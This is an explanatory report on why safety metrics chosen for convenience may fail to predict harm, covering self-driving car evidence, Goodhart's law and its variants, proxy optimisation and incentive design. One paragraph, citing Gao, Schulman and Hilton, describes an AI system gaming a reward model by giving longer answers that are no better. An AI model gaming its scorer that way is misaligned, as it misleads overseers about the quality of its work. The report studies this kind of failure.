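# Safety metrics chosen because they are easy to measure, and whether they predict harm

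## What is a safety metric meant to predict?

A safety metric is a number an organisation uses to judge how well it is preventing harm. Factories count injuries, refineries count leaks, companies developing self-driving cars count miles and crashes, and AI developers count the dangerous requests a model refuses. A few of these numbers measure harm directly. Most measure something else that people expect to rise and fall with harm, and they are useful only to the extent that this expectation is correct.

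In this report, the *outcome* is the harm that safety work exists to prevent, such as deaths, injuries or releases of toxic material. A *lagging metric* measures outcomes that have already happened, like crashes per million miles. A *leading metric* is one that people measure beforehand because they expect it to predict an outcome. A *proxy* is any quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters. Every leading metric is a proxy, and some lagging metrics are too. For example, people use the number of crashes in police files as a proxy for all crashes, including unreported ones. *Predictive validity* is how well a metric forecasts the outcome. Measuring it requires comparing the metric with the outcomes that followed.

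Suppose a company has tested its self-driving car with a human safety driver at the wheel and must now decide whether to run it without one. It has no record of driverless crashes because it has done no driverless driving. The company wants the car to kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, a standard engineers call positive risk balance. To decide, it needs something it can measure now that predicts whether the car will meet that standard.

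### Why the crash record comes too late

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), the safety engineers Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner describe the company's position as circular. They point out that only deployment at scale can show how safe the car is, but not knowing how safe it is counts against deploying it at scale.

Test driving provides only limited evidence of how deadly a car is. Suppose human drivers kill someone once in every 100 million miles, and the company completes 10 million test miles without a death. If deaths occur at random and at a steady rate, a car as deadly as human drivers would have about a 90% chance of completing those miles without a death (e^−0.1 ≈ 0.90). A car five times as deadly would still have about a 61% chance (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61), so the company's record would hardly distinguish between the two.

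Simulation adds miles, but if it draws only on recorded road data, the extra miles will not reveal hazards missing from that data. Koopman and Wagner imagine a generous programme of 10 billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded road data and checked against 10 million miles of road testing. A hazard that turns up once in 100 million miles on average has about a 37% chance (e^−1) of never appearing in the recorded data. One such hazard might be tolerable. If there are fifty, the company should expect to have missed about eighteen, and together those eighteen will turn up roughly once every five and a half million miles, though most of those encounters may end harmlessly. The company will also soon change the software, and Koopman and Wagner note that it could hardly afford to collect the full road evidence again when it does.

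So when the company decides whether to deploy, it has leading metrics, and lagging metrics can only show afterwards whether the decision was right. Koopman and Wagner would let it deploy on a reasonable expectation of safety if it has tested as much as is practical, engineered the car rigorously, and committed to monitoring near misses and other field data and fixing the problems they reveal before deaths accumulate. I think this is sensible, but it makes the leading metrics more important, because the company needs them to justify that expectation.

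### One measure can both lag and lead

Whether a metric is leading or lagging depends on the outcome it is meant to track. A count of minor crashes lags the driving errors that caused them, because the harm has already happened. The same count may also lead fatal crashes, which are rarer and mostly still to come. To use it to predict them, the company needs to know how many minor crashes occur for each fatal one, and that ratio has to stay stable. Koopman (2020), in *Leading and Lagging Metrics (Metrics Episode 6)*, warned that the ratio was known for human drivers but might differ for self-driving cars.

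The ratio of serious crashes to less serious ones does seem to differ between driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering about 271 million miles up to June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or worse, a 95% reduction, and 357 fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, an 82% reduction. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes and 435 airbag crashes over the same distance, or one serious crash for every seven or eight airbag crashes. Waymo had about 3 and 78, or one for every 26. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's airbag crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes instead of three. Because Waymo had so few serious crashes, its true ratio could be well away from one in 26.

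An outside comparison also suggests that the ratio of injury crashes to all crashes isn't constant. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a summary from IIHS, an American road-safety institute, reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers and its injury crash rate was 81% below. The two reductions would have been equal if the ratio were constant. Part of the explanation is that a driverless taxi often has nobody in it to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint that covers several operators, found injuries in 28% of the driverless crashes it compared and 66% of the human ones, and attributed about 42% of that gap to empty cars.

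In these figures the human ratio overstates the danger. It could understate the danger of a car that drove gently in traffic but failed to detect some rare object, because the forecast would be based on the car's few minor crashes.

Industrial safety specialists have argued for years over which measures are leading and which are lagging. In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2009) showed that an official British guide for hazardous plants was inconsistent. The share of safety alarms that fail in tests counts as leading under the guide's formal definition, but as lagging under its description of lagging metrics as measures of outcomes. Koopman treats near misses as possible predictors of crashes, whereas *Why a near miss is never a leading indicator*, a conference paper for chemical engineers, classes them as unwanted outcomes of a failed barrier. Both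 descriptions are accurate, because a near miss comes after one barrier fails and before the accident that the next failure may cause. Calling a metric "leading" therefore means little unless the outcome is specified.

Hopkins thought the labels mattered less than whether the events occur often enough to yield a rate. Which events are frequent enough depends on the scale, which he called a zoom effect. A regulator can track deaths across a whole industry, but a manager at one site may go years without a death and has to count something more frequent. By the same reasoning, a national road agency can judge safety from road deaths, but a company with fifty cars has too few deaths to do so. Frequency makes a rate measurable but doesn't show that the rate forecasts anything, which was Koopman's concern.

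### Koopman's candidates and his condition

Koopman's post of December 2020 lists many leading metrics that a company could use before deployment, some more closely related to driving on the road than others. Properties of the code, such as its complexity or the number of defects that automated checks find, are the least closely related. Measures of the development process are next, such as the share of defects that engineers catch in peer review or how much of a safety standard the company has covered.

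Other measures, closer to what happens on the road, cover how thoroughly the company has examined the car's operational design domain, meaning the streets, weather and other conditions in which it intends the car to drive. They include whether testing has reached all of the domain, whether the catalogue of scenarios spans it, and whether the perception software has a category for every object in it. The closest measures are of the driving itself, such as the fraction of time the car follows too closely to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes in a panic, or how often it passes too near a pedestrian.

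Koopman also wants the company to track gaps in its own knowledge. The safety case, which is the structured argument and evidence that the car is acceptably safe, may omit some hazards. The rate of surprises in testing can also reveal gaps. If serious problems appear every day and come from missing requirements or missing tests, the company will struggle to argue that it is ready.

He divides these candidates into at least two broad types. A *progress metric* measures how far the work is from 100% of some target, such as the share of code that tests have exercised. Running every line once does not prove the code correct, but leaving half of it untested is a problem. A *product quality metric* measures how well the car performs, such as how often it makes an unsafe manoeuvre or misclassifies an object. Those numbers may rise when the company extends the domain or changes the design, but they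 should settle near zero before deployment.

Hopkins drew much the same distinction for industrial inspections. A plant can complete every equipment test on schedule and still find that many items fail. Similarly, if the car company has run 100% of its planned scenarios, its testing team has finished its work, but the car may have failed many of them. A dashboard that shows only the completion rate, and not the car's failure rate, can look excellent just before the company makes a bad decision.

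Koopman warns against measuring things "that are easy to measure or that you can think of" when they do not predict safety outcomes. He proposes supporting each leading metric with an argument that links it to the lagging metrics it should predict. The link may be indirect, and he accepts as a starting point the idea that a safe car needs good engineering and good code. But he rejects choosing a metric because it is available, without making such an argument.

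This condition requires reasons, and the post gives no data showing that any metric on its list predicts crashes, so the listed metrics have to meet it too. The condition also applies to the practice Koopman described as the most common at the time, which was to hope that a car's performance with a safety driver would predict its performance without one. The safety driver prevents some crashes, and removing the driver changes the system whose safety the company wants to predict.

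Evidence that a metric predicts harm for human drivers may not apply to automated cars. *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018) presents a framework that RAND, an American research organisation, developed after a request from Uber's self-driving unit. It cites research connecting human drivers' traffic infractions with their later crashes, most strongly for failing to yield and disobeying signals. The report assumes that something similar could hold for automated cars, but concedes that it might not. There is good reason for doubt, because a person who runs red lights may be careless in many other ways, whereas software that misreads one unusual signal may handle everything else well.

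### Three different faults

A metric can fail because it is imprecise, because it measures the wrong thing, or because it stops working once people optimize for it. The following sections examine each fault separately, since fixing one may not fix another.

Imprecision is the easiest problem to fix. If the company has recorded four minor crashes, a count that small typically varies by about two in either direction through chance alone, or half its value. A count of a hundred typically varies by about ten, or a tenth of its value. More miles, or a clearer definition of what counts as a crash, will make the estimate more precise.

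More miles of data do not fix a metric that measures the wrong thing. Jang gives an example from federal crash reports, in which a tow is a poor sign of a severe crash when the towed car is automated. The reports contained 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed, against 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. Jang's explanation is that fleet operators collect any car that cannot resume driving itself, whatever the damage. When any tow counted towards severity, same-direction sideswipes made up 2.2 times the human share of crashes. When only the other vehicle's tow counted, the figure fell to 0.34 times. More reports would have made the first figure more precise, but it would still have reflected the fleets' towing practices.

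*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after. A score can have construct validity without predictive validity. For example, a test of a self-driving car's perception might measure perception accurately but predict few crashes if bad planning causes most of the car's crashes.

The third fault can appear in a metric that used to work. Once pay or approval depends on a number, people have a reason to improve the number in whatever way is easiest. This problem is closely related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Hopkins noticed that people can do this without cheating. A manager whose target is the number of staff trained can, in good conscience, shorten the course and train more people. Faking a rate of equipment failure takes some dishonesty, which is one reason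 Hopkins was warier of tying bonuses to counts of safety activity than to failure rates.

Fraade-Blanar and colleagues ask that a measure of automated-vehicle safety be reliable, valid and hard to manipulate, which covers all three faults. They also ask that it be feasible to collect at reasonable cost. This last requirement is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the measure predicts harm, and it is the one convenient metrics meet most easily. Total mileage, for example, is cheap to collect and simple to verify, but in their RAND framework they find no relation between mileage and safety without information about the conditions and challenges the car met.

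## Is choosing a weak proxy the same mistake as Goodhart's law?

Choosing a weak proxy is a different mistake from the one Goodhart's law describes, although people often blame the law when a safety metric turns out to be useless. Goodhart's law is about a metric that worked until people began using it as a target, whereas a weak proxy never predicted harm in the first place. Both mistakes leave an organisation trusting a bad metric, but they show up in different data and need different fixes.

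### What Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern wrote

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, was writing about central banks' attempts to control inflation in the early 1970s. The banks looked for something they could steer more directly than inflation itself. As he recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018), each country tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had most steadily tracked national income, and hence inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had made their targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". His paper, which Goodhart (1984) reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management*, dealt with Britain's unhappy experience of a monetary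 policy it had adopted in 1971. In a web note, McIntyre (2000) gives a standard explanation of the law, which is that financial institutions can easily invent new types of asset.

The central banks chose the measure with the best record, and it still failed. Targeting may not explain all of the failure, because a measure chosen for its past fit usually fit partly by chance and would have done worse later even if nobody had targeted it. Goodhart himself calls his remark a "throwaway line" based on limited observation.

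The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion about social programmes in the same decade. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was police forces judged by the share of crimes they solved. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, probably including some they had not committed, which made the sentencing less just as well as the figures less accurate.

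The best-known wording of the law is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the auditing of British universities, *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which Goodhart quotes: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". McIntyre notes that Strathern was following an earlier discussion by Keith Hoskin. Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it leaves out the statistical regularity and his cautious "tend to", so it applies to every measure that anyone targets.

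### A metric that never worked and a metric that stopped working

Suppose a chemical company counts safety meetings. It looks back over ten years and finds that plants with many meetings leaked as often as plants with few. The count was a weak proxy from the start, so it would have failed even if nobody had misused it.

Now suppose the company counts overdue valve inspections, and over the same ten years the plants with the longest backlogs did leak more. The company then ties managers' bonuses to reducing the backlog. Managers postpone the due dates, so the backlog shrinks but the leaks continue. This is Goodhart's law, because the backlog predicted leaks until the company paid people to reduce it.

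The company can use old records to check whether the meeting count predicts leaks. To check whether the backlog still predicts them once it is a target, the company needs leak data from after it introduced the bonus, because nobody had a reason to move the dates before then. Abolishing the bonus might restore the backlog's value, but no change in incentives will make the meeting count predict leaks. Campbell similarly thought that school achievement tests could be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but that they lost their value once the scores became the goal of the teaching.

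### Four ways a metric and a goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish four variants, and their definitions are broader than Goodhart's remark about control.

*Regressional Goodhart* happens because anyone who selects on an imperfect metric also selects on its errors. If a company gives a contract to the depot with the lowest injury rate out of fifty, that depot is probably safer than average, but it has probably also been lucky. Its rate will tend to rise the next year even if nothing at the depot changes. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and calls this the easiest variant to beat, using Bayes' rule. For the depot, that means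 discounting its good record according to how well past injury rates predict future ones. The discount makes the forecast more accurate, but a company with only this metric will still choose the same depot.

*Extremal Goodhart* happens when selection reaches values where the old relationship no longer holds. Among plants that open up a pump for inspection one to four times a year, more inspections might go with fewer leaks. But the plant with the most inspections might open its pump every week and cause leaks by reassembling it badly. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a fault in the measurement itself, in which a wind gauge reads too low, and so understates the danger, once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for.

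*Causal Goodhart* happens when the people in charge intervene in a way that breaks the link between the metric and harm. Well-run plants may have both clean floors and few fires, because careful managers attend to both. If head office sends in cleaners, the floors get cleaner but the fire risk stays the same. Similarly, a company could recalibrate its gas detectors to sound less often, which would reduce the number of logged alarms but not the leaks.

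A metric can lose its predictive validity because of a change that makes plants safer. If head office trains every manager to the same high standard, floors and fire safety may both improve, but clean floors will no longer distinguish the safer plants because the quality of management no longer varies between them.

*Adversarial Goodhart* involves another party with different aims. For example, if a refinery selects contractors for their low injury rates, a contractor may respond by recording injuries as first aid. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases in which the organisation creates the motive, for instance by paying a bonus, from cases in which people exploit a choice they know is coming. The contractor is an example of the second kind, because its motive is to win the work.

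The regressional, extremal and causal variants can therefore all occur even when nobody is rewarded for the number, so removing bonuses deals with only part of the problem. For example, a regulator who ranks plants without telling them will still favour lucky ones.

The variants also call for different precautions. Manheim argues in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that the regressional and extremal kinds come from optimizing too hard, and that people can limit them by optimizing less and checking the result independently before moving into unfamiliar conditions. He is less hopeful about causal mistakes. For example, someone who kills birds to protect crops, without realizing that the birds also eat insects, may not see the damage until much later.

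Researchers classify some of these errors differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a program that scores an AI system's answers. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so the program learns to favour length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper calls this causal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant would call it a regressional or extremal error, because it involves selecting on a misunderstood correlation.

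### What each mistake costs

A simple calculation shows the losses from a weak proxy and from gaming separately. Suppose many industrial sites each have a score on some metric and a true level of safety, with higher safety meaning less harm. Both are standard normal (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and their correlation is *r*. A company picks the best tenth of sites by the metric, perhaps to decide which need fewer inspections.

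The cut-off for the top tenth is 1.2816 standard deviations above the mean. The average score above it is the height of the bell curve at that point divided by the share selected, or 0.1755 / 0.1 = 1.755. A site with score *m* has an expected safety of *rm*, so the selected sites are safer than average by 1.755*r* standard deviations. This is 1.40 at *r* = 0.8 and 0.35 at *r* = 0.2.

Judging by the scores alone, we would expect an advantage of 1.755 in both cases. The actual advantage is four-fifths of that with the strong metric and one-fifth with the weak one, even though nobody has cheated. This shortfall is called regressional Goodhart, and it is larger for weaker proxies.

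Then suppose the sites start gaming the metric, by amounts that vary from site to site and are unrelated to safety or to the original scores. If this doubles the metric's variance, its standard deviation grows by a factor of √2, about 1.41, while its covariance with safety stays the same. The metric's correlation with safety therefore falls by the same factor.

| Metric | *r* before gaming | Safety gain | *r* after gaming | Safety gain |
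|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.80 | 1.40 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The gamed strong metric still yields nearly three times as much safety as the ungamed weak one. Gaming would have to add fifteen times the strong metric's original variance to lower its correlation to 0.2. On these assumptions, choosing a bad proxy reduces safety far more than a moderate amount of gaming does, and an organisation that carefully guards a weak metric against manipulation protects very little safety by doing so.

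However, the result of this calculation depends on assuming that safety and the metric are jointly normal, with the same correlation at the top of the range as in the middle. It also depends on assuming that gaming is normally distributed, is independent of everything else, and takes no time or money away from safety.

Less safe sites probably game the metric more, because they have more to hide. Suppose the gaming has the same variance as before but a correlation of −0.5 with true safety. The gain then falls to 0.48 for the strong metric and to −0.39 for the weak one, so a company using the weak metric would do better to choose its sites at random. If every site inflated its score by the same amount, the ranking would not change and the company would pick the same sites, but the rise in the average score would not mean that safety had improved.

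The bell curve matters most when the company selects only a few sites. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a metric as the goal plus an error and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the error is normally distributed. When large errors are common enough (when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores.

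Even a few false scores can distort the top of a ranking. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 sites have average safety but get perfect scores because they never record injuries, while the strong metric works normally for the rest. The gain from choosing the top-scoring hundred drops only from 1.40 to about 1.30. But the top ten will be the ten sites with false records, so the gain from choosing the top ten falls from about 2.1 to zero. False records are therefore much more likely to mislead a company that gives a prize to its safest site than one that sorts its sites into better and worse halves.

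### Neth's conditions for harm

So far the company has only sorted sites, without changing how safe any of them is. In practice, a target also changes where sites spend their money. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks when maximizing a proxy makes things worse. He starts from a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which the true value of a situation depends on several features, but the proxy counts only some of them. Resources are limited, and increasing any feature uses more of them.

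In his simplest example, true value is the sum of two features, *x* and *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and the budget allows any combination for which 2^*x* + 2^*y* is at most 20. In a factory, *x* could be protection against falls and *y* protection against explosions. The best plan within the budget has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If head office measures only *x* and the plant maximizes it, the plant will shift every resource from preventing explosions to preventing falls, because each shift raises *x* a little. It ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero.

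This is an instance of a general result that Neth takes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Maximizing a proxy drives every feature it omits to its lowest possible value. This happens even if nobody falsifies anything and the proxy measures something valuable, such as protection against falls.

Whether the result counts as harm depends on where the plant started. If it started with 3 of each, its total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, its total rises from 4 to 4.25, because it had been using only 8 of its 20 units of budget and the target made it use the rest.

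Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offered a condition called Compactness to capture when maximizing a proxy does harm. Roughly, it requires that nobody can keep changing the features without limit, in any direction, unless the cost rises above the budget or true value falls below any chosen level. Neth finds it too weak in one respect and too strong in another. It guarantees harm only if some omitted feature can fall far enough, and in the example *y* stops at zero. It also excludes any case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although maximizing a proxy can plainly do damage in such cases. He proposes two conditions instead:

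- *Minimal Balance*: in every best affordable situation, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best result.
- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every affordable situation with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they were.

Both factories satisfy Minimal Balance, but only the one that starts with 3 of each satisfies Actual Balance. That factory could lose more by neglecting explosions than it could gain by preventing falls. A real plant that already spends sensibly on both hazards is probably in the same position, so a single target may be most dangerous to plants that were doing well without it.

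Neth's results concern only the long run. They don't show how fast the decline happens, and a plant that raises its proxy slightly may well become safer. A legal minimum for the omitted feature would also limit the damage. If inspectors kept *y* at 2 or above, the plant that began with 3 of each could raise *x* only to 4, and its total would stay at 6.

Neth also considers stopping when things get worse. He finds this plausible for public policy, but points out that someone must be able to tell that true value is falling, which is hard when effects are delayed. It is especially hard for explosions, because a plant can neglect its pipes for years before one happens.

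### Targets that keep working

Strathern's sentence can't be true of every target. *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, an essay in the newsletter *Back of Mind*, points out that Goodhart was hardly opposed to targets, since he was an international adviser on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989, which the essay describes as the birth of modern inflation targeting. The essay's clearest counterexample is a vaccination programme that aims to reduce smallpox cases. The number of cases remains a good measure because it is what the programme is trying to reduce. The essay concludes that Goodhart's law applies to intermediate measures that people use because of a statistical relationship with what they want, and that measuring the result directly may raise problems of accuracy but avoids Goodhart's law.

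A reader commenting on the essay disputes the counterexample. Health officials count detected or reported cases, and they could lower either number by testing less or by frightening the people who report. The reader adds that a central bank can be held responsible for inflation, but there would be obvious problems if it also compiled the inflation statistics.

The essay is right about Strathern's wording, and the selection calculation supports it, since a metric can lose much of its correlation with safety and still be worth using. The comment shows that a target can be manipulated even when it measures the outcome itself. The risk also depends on who does the counting and how easily someone can change the count without changing the harm. A company would find it much harder to hide a death than a sprained wrist, particularly if the police or a coroner record the death independently.

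To avoid the problem, the essay recommends specifying the desired result and the available resources where possible, and leaving the method to the people doing the work. Safety managers often can't do this because the harm is too rare to judge performance by. They have to rely on leading metrics, whose statistical relationship to harm is the kind Goodhart's original remark covers. In that case, the essay endorses using several overlapping measures, replacing them regularly, and treating a bad reading as a reason to investigate rather than to punish. That lowers the stakes of a bad reading, though some managers will still want to avoid an investigation.

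## Why do organisations drift towards what is easy to count?

Safety managers who rely on leading metrics often choose the ones that are easiest to count rather than the ones that best predict harm. They do this partly because easy metrics have real advantages. Pay schemes, habits of thought and pressure from outsiders also push people towards easy metrics, whether or not they care about safety.

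### What easy metrics do well

In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) describes the ideal metric as free, understandable, fair, incorruptible and immediate. A count of minor injuries or completed inspections does well on most of these. The site already keeps the records, so the count costs little. Head office gets a new figure every month, can compare forty sites on one page, and seldom has to argue about what the figure is. An engineer who spends a week at a site and concludes that its maintenance is poor may know more about the risk of an explosion than the count shows. But her visit is expensive, and the site manager will probably dispute her conclusion, as might another engineer.

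The most important advantage of easily counted events is their frequency, because harm at a single site can be too rare to show how dangerous the site is. Suppose a company's sites average one death each every ten years, and their true death rates vary around that average with a standard deviation of half its size. The true yearly rates then have a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025, while the yearly counts of deaths have a variance of about 0.1025, nearly all of it chance. The correlation between a site's deaths in one year and its true rate is therefore √(0.0025/0.1025), or about 0.16. A leading metric that had a correlation of 0.3 with the true rate would rank the sites better than last year's deaths. Ten years of deaths would do better still, at about 0.45, but only if the sites had not changed in that time.

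A company can have good reason to measure an easy proxy instead of the harm itself. But a manager choosing a metric this month can see only what it costs and how soon the figures will arrive, not how well it predicts deaths, because measuring that would take years of death records from many sites. This alone pushes the choice towards convenience, even if everyone involved would prefer a metric that predicts deaths.

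### Pay draws effort towards the measured task

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of what happens to people's other work when a company pays them to improve one number. Its main example is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which tests can measure, and higher-order thinking, which they can't. The same model fits a site manager who divides her effort between preventing minor injuries, which the company counts, and preventing pipework ruptures, for which it has no good measure.

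Her effort on injuries is *t*₁ and her effort on pipework is *t*₂. The company gains *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) from this work, which takes time and trouble that she values at *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂). The company can't observe her effort and sees only a signal of the measured task, *x* = *t*₁ + *ε*, where *ε* is random error with variance *σ*². It pays her a fixed sum plus a bonus of *α* for each unit of *x*. She dislikes uncertain pay to a degree *r*, so a bonus that depends on luck is worth less to her than its average value. The best bonus rate for both parties together maximises *B* − *C* − ½*rα*²*σ*², given that she will choose the efforts that suit her best.

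If she does some of both tasks, the best bonus rate is:

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − (*C*₁₂)²/*C*₂₂)]

The subscripts mark rates of change. *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on injuries, and *B*₂ is the value of a little more on pipework. *C*₁₂ measures how much working on one task makes the other more burdensome. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is how much effort she withdraws from pipework for each unit she adds to injuries. The top of the fraction is therefore the value of the added effort on injuries minus the value of the effort lost from pipework. The bottom lowers the bonus when the signal is noisy and she dislikes risk.

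Suppose the company measures injury prevention perfectly (*σ*² = 0), *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are both 1, and *C*₁₂ is 0.5. If the two kinds of effort are equally valuable (*B*₁ = *B*₂ = 1), the best bonus rate is 0.5, compared with 1 if the tasks did not compete. If effort on pipework is worth twice as much as effort on preventing injuries, the best bonus rate is zero. If it is worth more than twice as much, the company would do better to penalise good injury figures than to reward them. A more accurate injury count would not help, because the count is already perfect.

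However, *C*₁₂ could be negative. A manager who walks round the plant looking for trip hazards may also notice a leaking valve, in which case work on one task makes the other easier. If *C*₁₂ is −0.5 and the two efforts are equally valuable, the best bonus rate rises to 1.5. A dispute about whether injury bonuses endanger a plant is therefore largely a factual dispute about whether the two kinds of work compete for the manager's attention or support each other.

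Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for jobs that are worthless if the unmeasured part gets no attention. They assume that the worker will do a certain amount of work for its own sake and doesn't mind how she divides her effort between tasks. On a fixed wage, she does that amount, and the employer can ask her to divide it sensibly. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, gives her a reason to spend all her time on it, which makes the job worthless. A penalty on the measured task would make her abandon it and work less overall. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, even if she doesn't mind risk.

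Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why householders seldom pay builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial buyers, who can specify and check the quality of the work, pay such bonuses more often. The result depends heavily on workers making some effort without extra pay. That seems a reasonable assumption for pipework, since most engineers want to prevent explosions, but if nobody would maintain the pipes without extra pay, a fixed wage would not protect them.

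The paper's evidence comes mostly from the contracts that firms choose. In the American electronics industry, how hard managers found it to measure each person's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents on commission. McDonald's and Burger King franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus. These patterns fit the model, but they don't show that quality falls when firms pay for quantity. Experiments on that question have had mixed results. *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) found that piece rates could raise quality as well as quantity, apparently because workers took them as a sign that the employer was good at monitoring them.

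The drift towards what is easy to count is most serious where the person giving the score can't judge the part that matters. *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2026) makes this argument about doctors whose performance reviews depend on patient ratings. Patients notice bedside manner at once but often can't judge a clinical decision, so a doctor may spend more time on bedside manner and less on clinical decisions. The paper recommends adding longer-term outcomes such as recovery rates. A hospital can do that because many patients recover or fail to recover every month, but explosions at a chemical plant are too rare to provide a comparable record.

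Another remedy in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model is to put the tasks that are easiest to measure in one job and the rest in another, with stronger incentives for the first. A plant could pay one manager partly by the injury count and employ a separate pipework engineer on a fixed salary. This protects the engineer's time, though the two would still compete for budget and permission to shut down equipment.

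### Why companies pay for the wrong thing anyway

In the multitask model, a careful employer foresees that a bonus will divert effort and so weakens or drops it, but real employers often don't. The management scholar Steven Kerr collected examples in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). Universities hope for good teaching but promote people mainly for research. An insurance company that wanted good performance rewarded attendance instead, because its rules for merit raises penalised absence but did little to distinguish good work from average work.

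Kerr's proposed causes include a fascination with "objective" criteria and too much emphasis on behaviour that is easy to see. Managers want a simple standard they can defend, and the visible parts of a job provide one. A lecturer's publications and a clerk's absences are easier to record than an inspiring lecture or a tactful letter to a customer. Kerr's essay offers only examples and a diagnosis, so it can't show how common the mistake is or how much harm it does.

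*On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises accounting research for concluding from Kerr that a company only has to measure and pay for the right thing. It argues that this research reduces an organisation's reward system to its bonus plan and neglects the other ways in which the organisation influences behaviour. For safety, those might include whom the company promotes, and whether a supervisor who stops production over a faulty gauge is thanked or reprimanded. In these ways, even a plant with no safety bonus could teach its staff that only output matters.

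### When the measure replaces the goal in people's minds

In the multitask model, the manager knows that the injury count is not the same as safety but pursues a low count because of the bonus. People can also mistake the count for safety. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002), call the underlying process attribute substitution. A person who is asked a hard question answers an easier one that comes readily to mind, without realising that the question has changed.

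One example is a survey that asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the correlation between the answers was 0.12. When the dating question came first, it was 0.66. The students who were asked about dating first seem to have judged their general happiness by their dating lives, which were fresh in their minds. This kind of substitution happens only when a question is hard to answer directly, a related answer is readily available, and no deliberate check catches the switch.

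The safety of a refinery is hard to judge, so a manager who has just seen a chart of last quarter's injuries may judge it by the injury count instead. Expertise may not prevent this. In his Nobel lecture (2002), Kahneman recalled that his first joint article with Amos Tversky found systematic errors in the casual statistical judgements of researchers well trained in statistics.

In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) studied the same tendency in managers and called it surrogation. For instance, a company that wants loyal customers might track a satisfaction score, and its managers would be surrogating if they made decisions as though the score were loyalty itself. The researchers used Kahneman and Frederick's theory to predict that managers would do this most when their pay depended on a single measure of the company's strategy, and less when it depended on several. Two experiments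 supported both predictions.

The comparison is informative because both groups had a financial reason to care about their measures. Using several measures of the same goal may help people remember that each is an imperfect sign of it. Managers are also less likely to treat a measure as the goal itself if they helped choose the strategy, although deliberating about the options without taking part in the choice does not seem to have the same effect.

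Removing the bonus may not solve the problem either. *Surrogation*, a later study, found that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers treat it as the goal, even with no pay attached. It also found support for the idea that treating the measure as the goal takes less mental effort than keeping the two separate. This suggests that a safety dashboard can narrow a manager's attention even in a company that doesn't tie pay to the numbers on it.

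These experiments concern business strategy, and a plant manager has information that their participants lacked, such as the smell of a leak or a warning from a worried operator. Still, the vaguer the goal, the easier it should be to substitute a measure for it, and Manheim connects surrogation with goals that an organisation has never properly specified. If a board has never decided whether "safe" means few injuries or a low chance of a disaster, its members can start to treat a low injury count as safety without deciding to.

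### Numbers as a defence against outsiders

Organisations produce some numbers mainly for outsiders. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to strict quantitative rules when outsiders distrust their judgement and are strong enough to challenge it. One of his main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. Railways, electricity companies and rival government agencies contested its projects, and the Corps responded by making its cost-benefit analysis increasingly formal and uniform. French state engineers also calculated costs and benefits, but their position was secure, so they could rely more openly on their own judgement.

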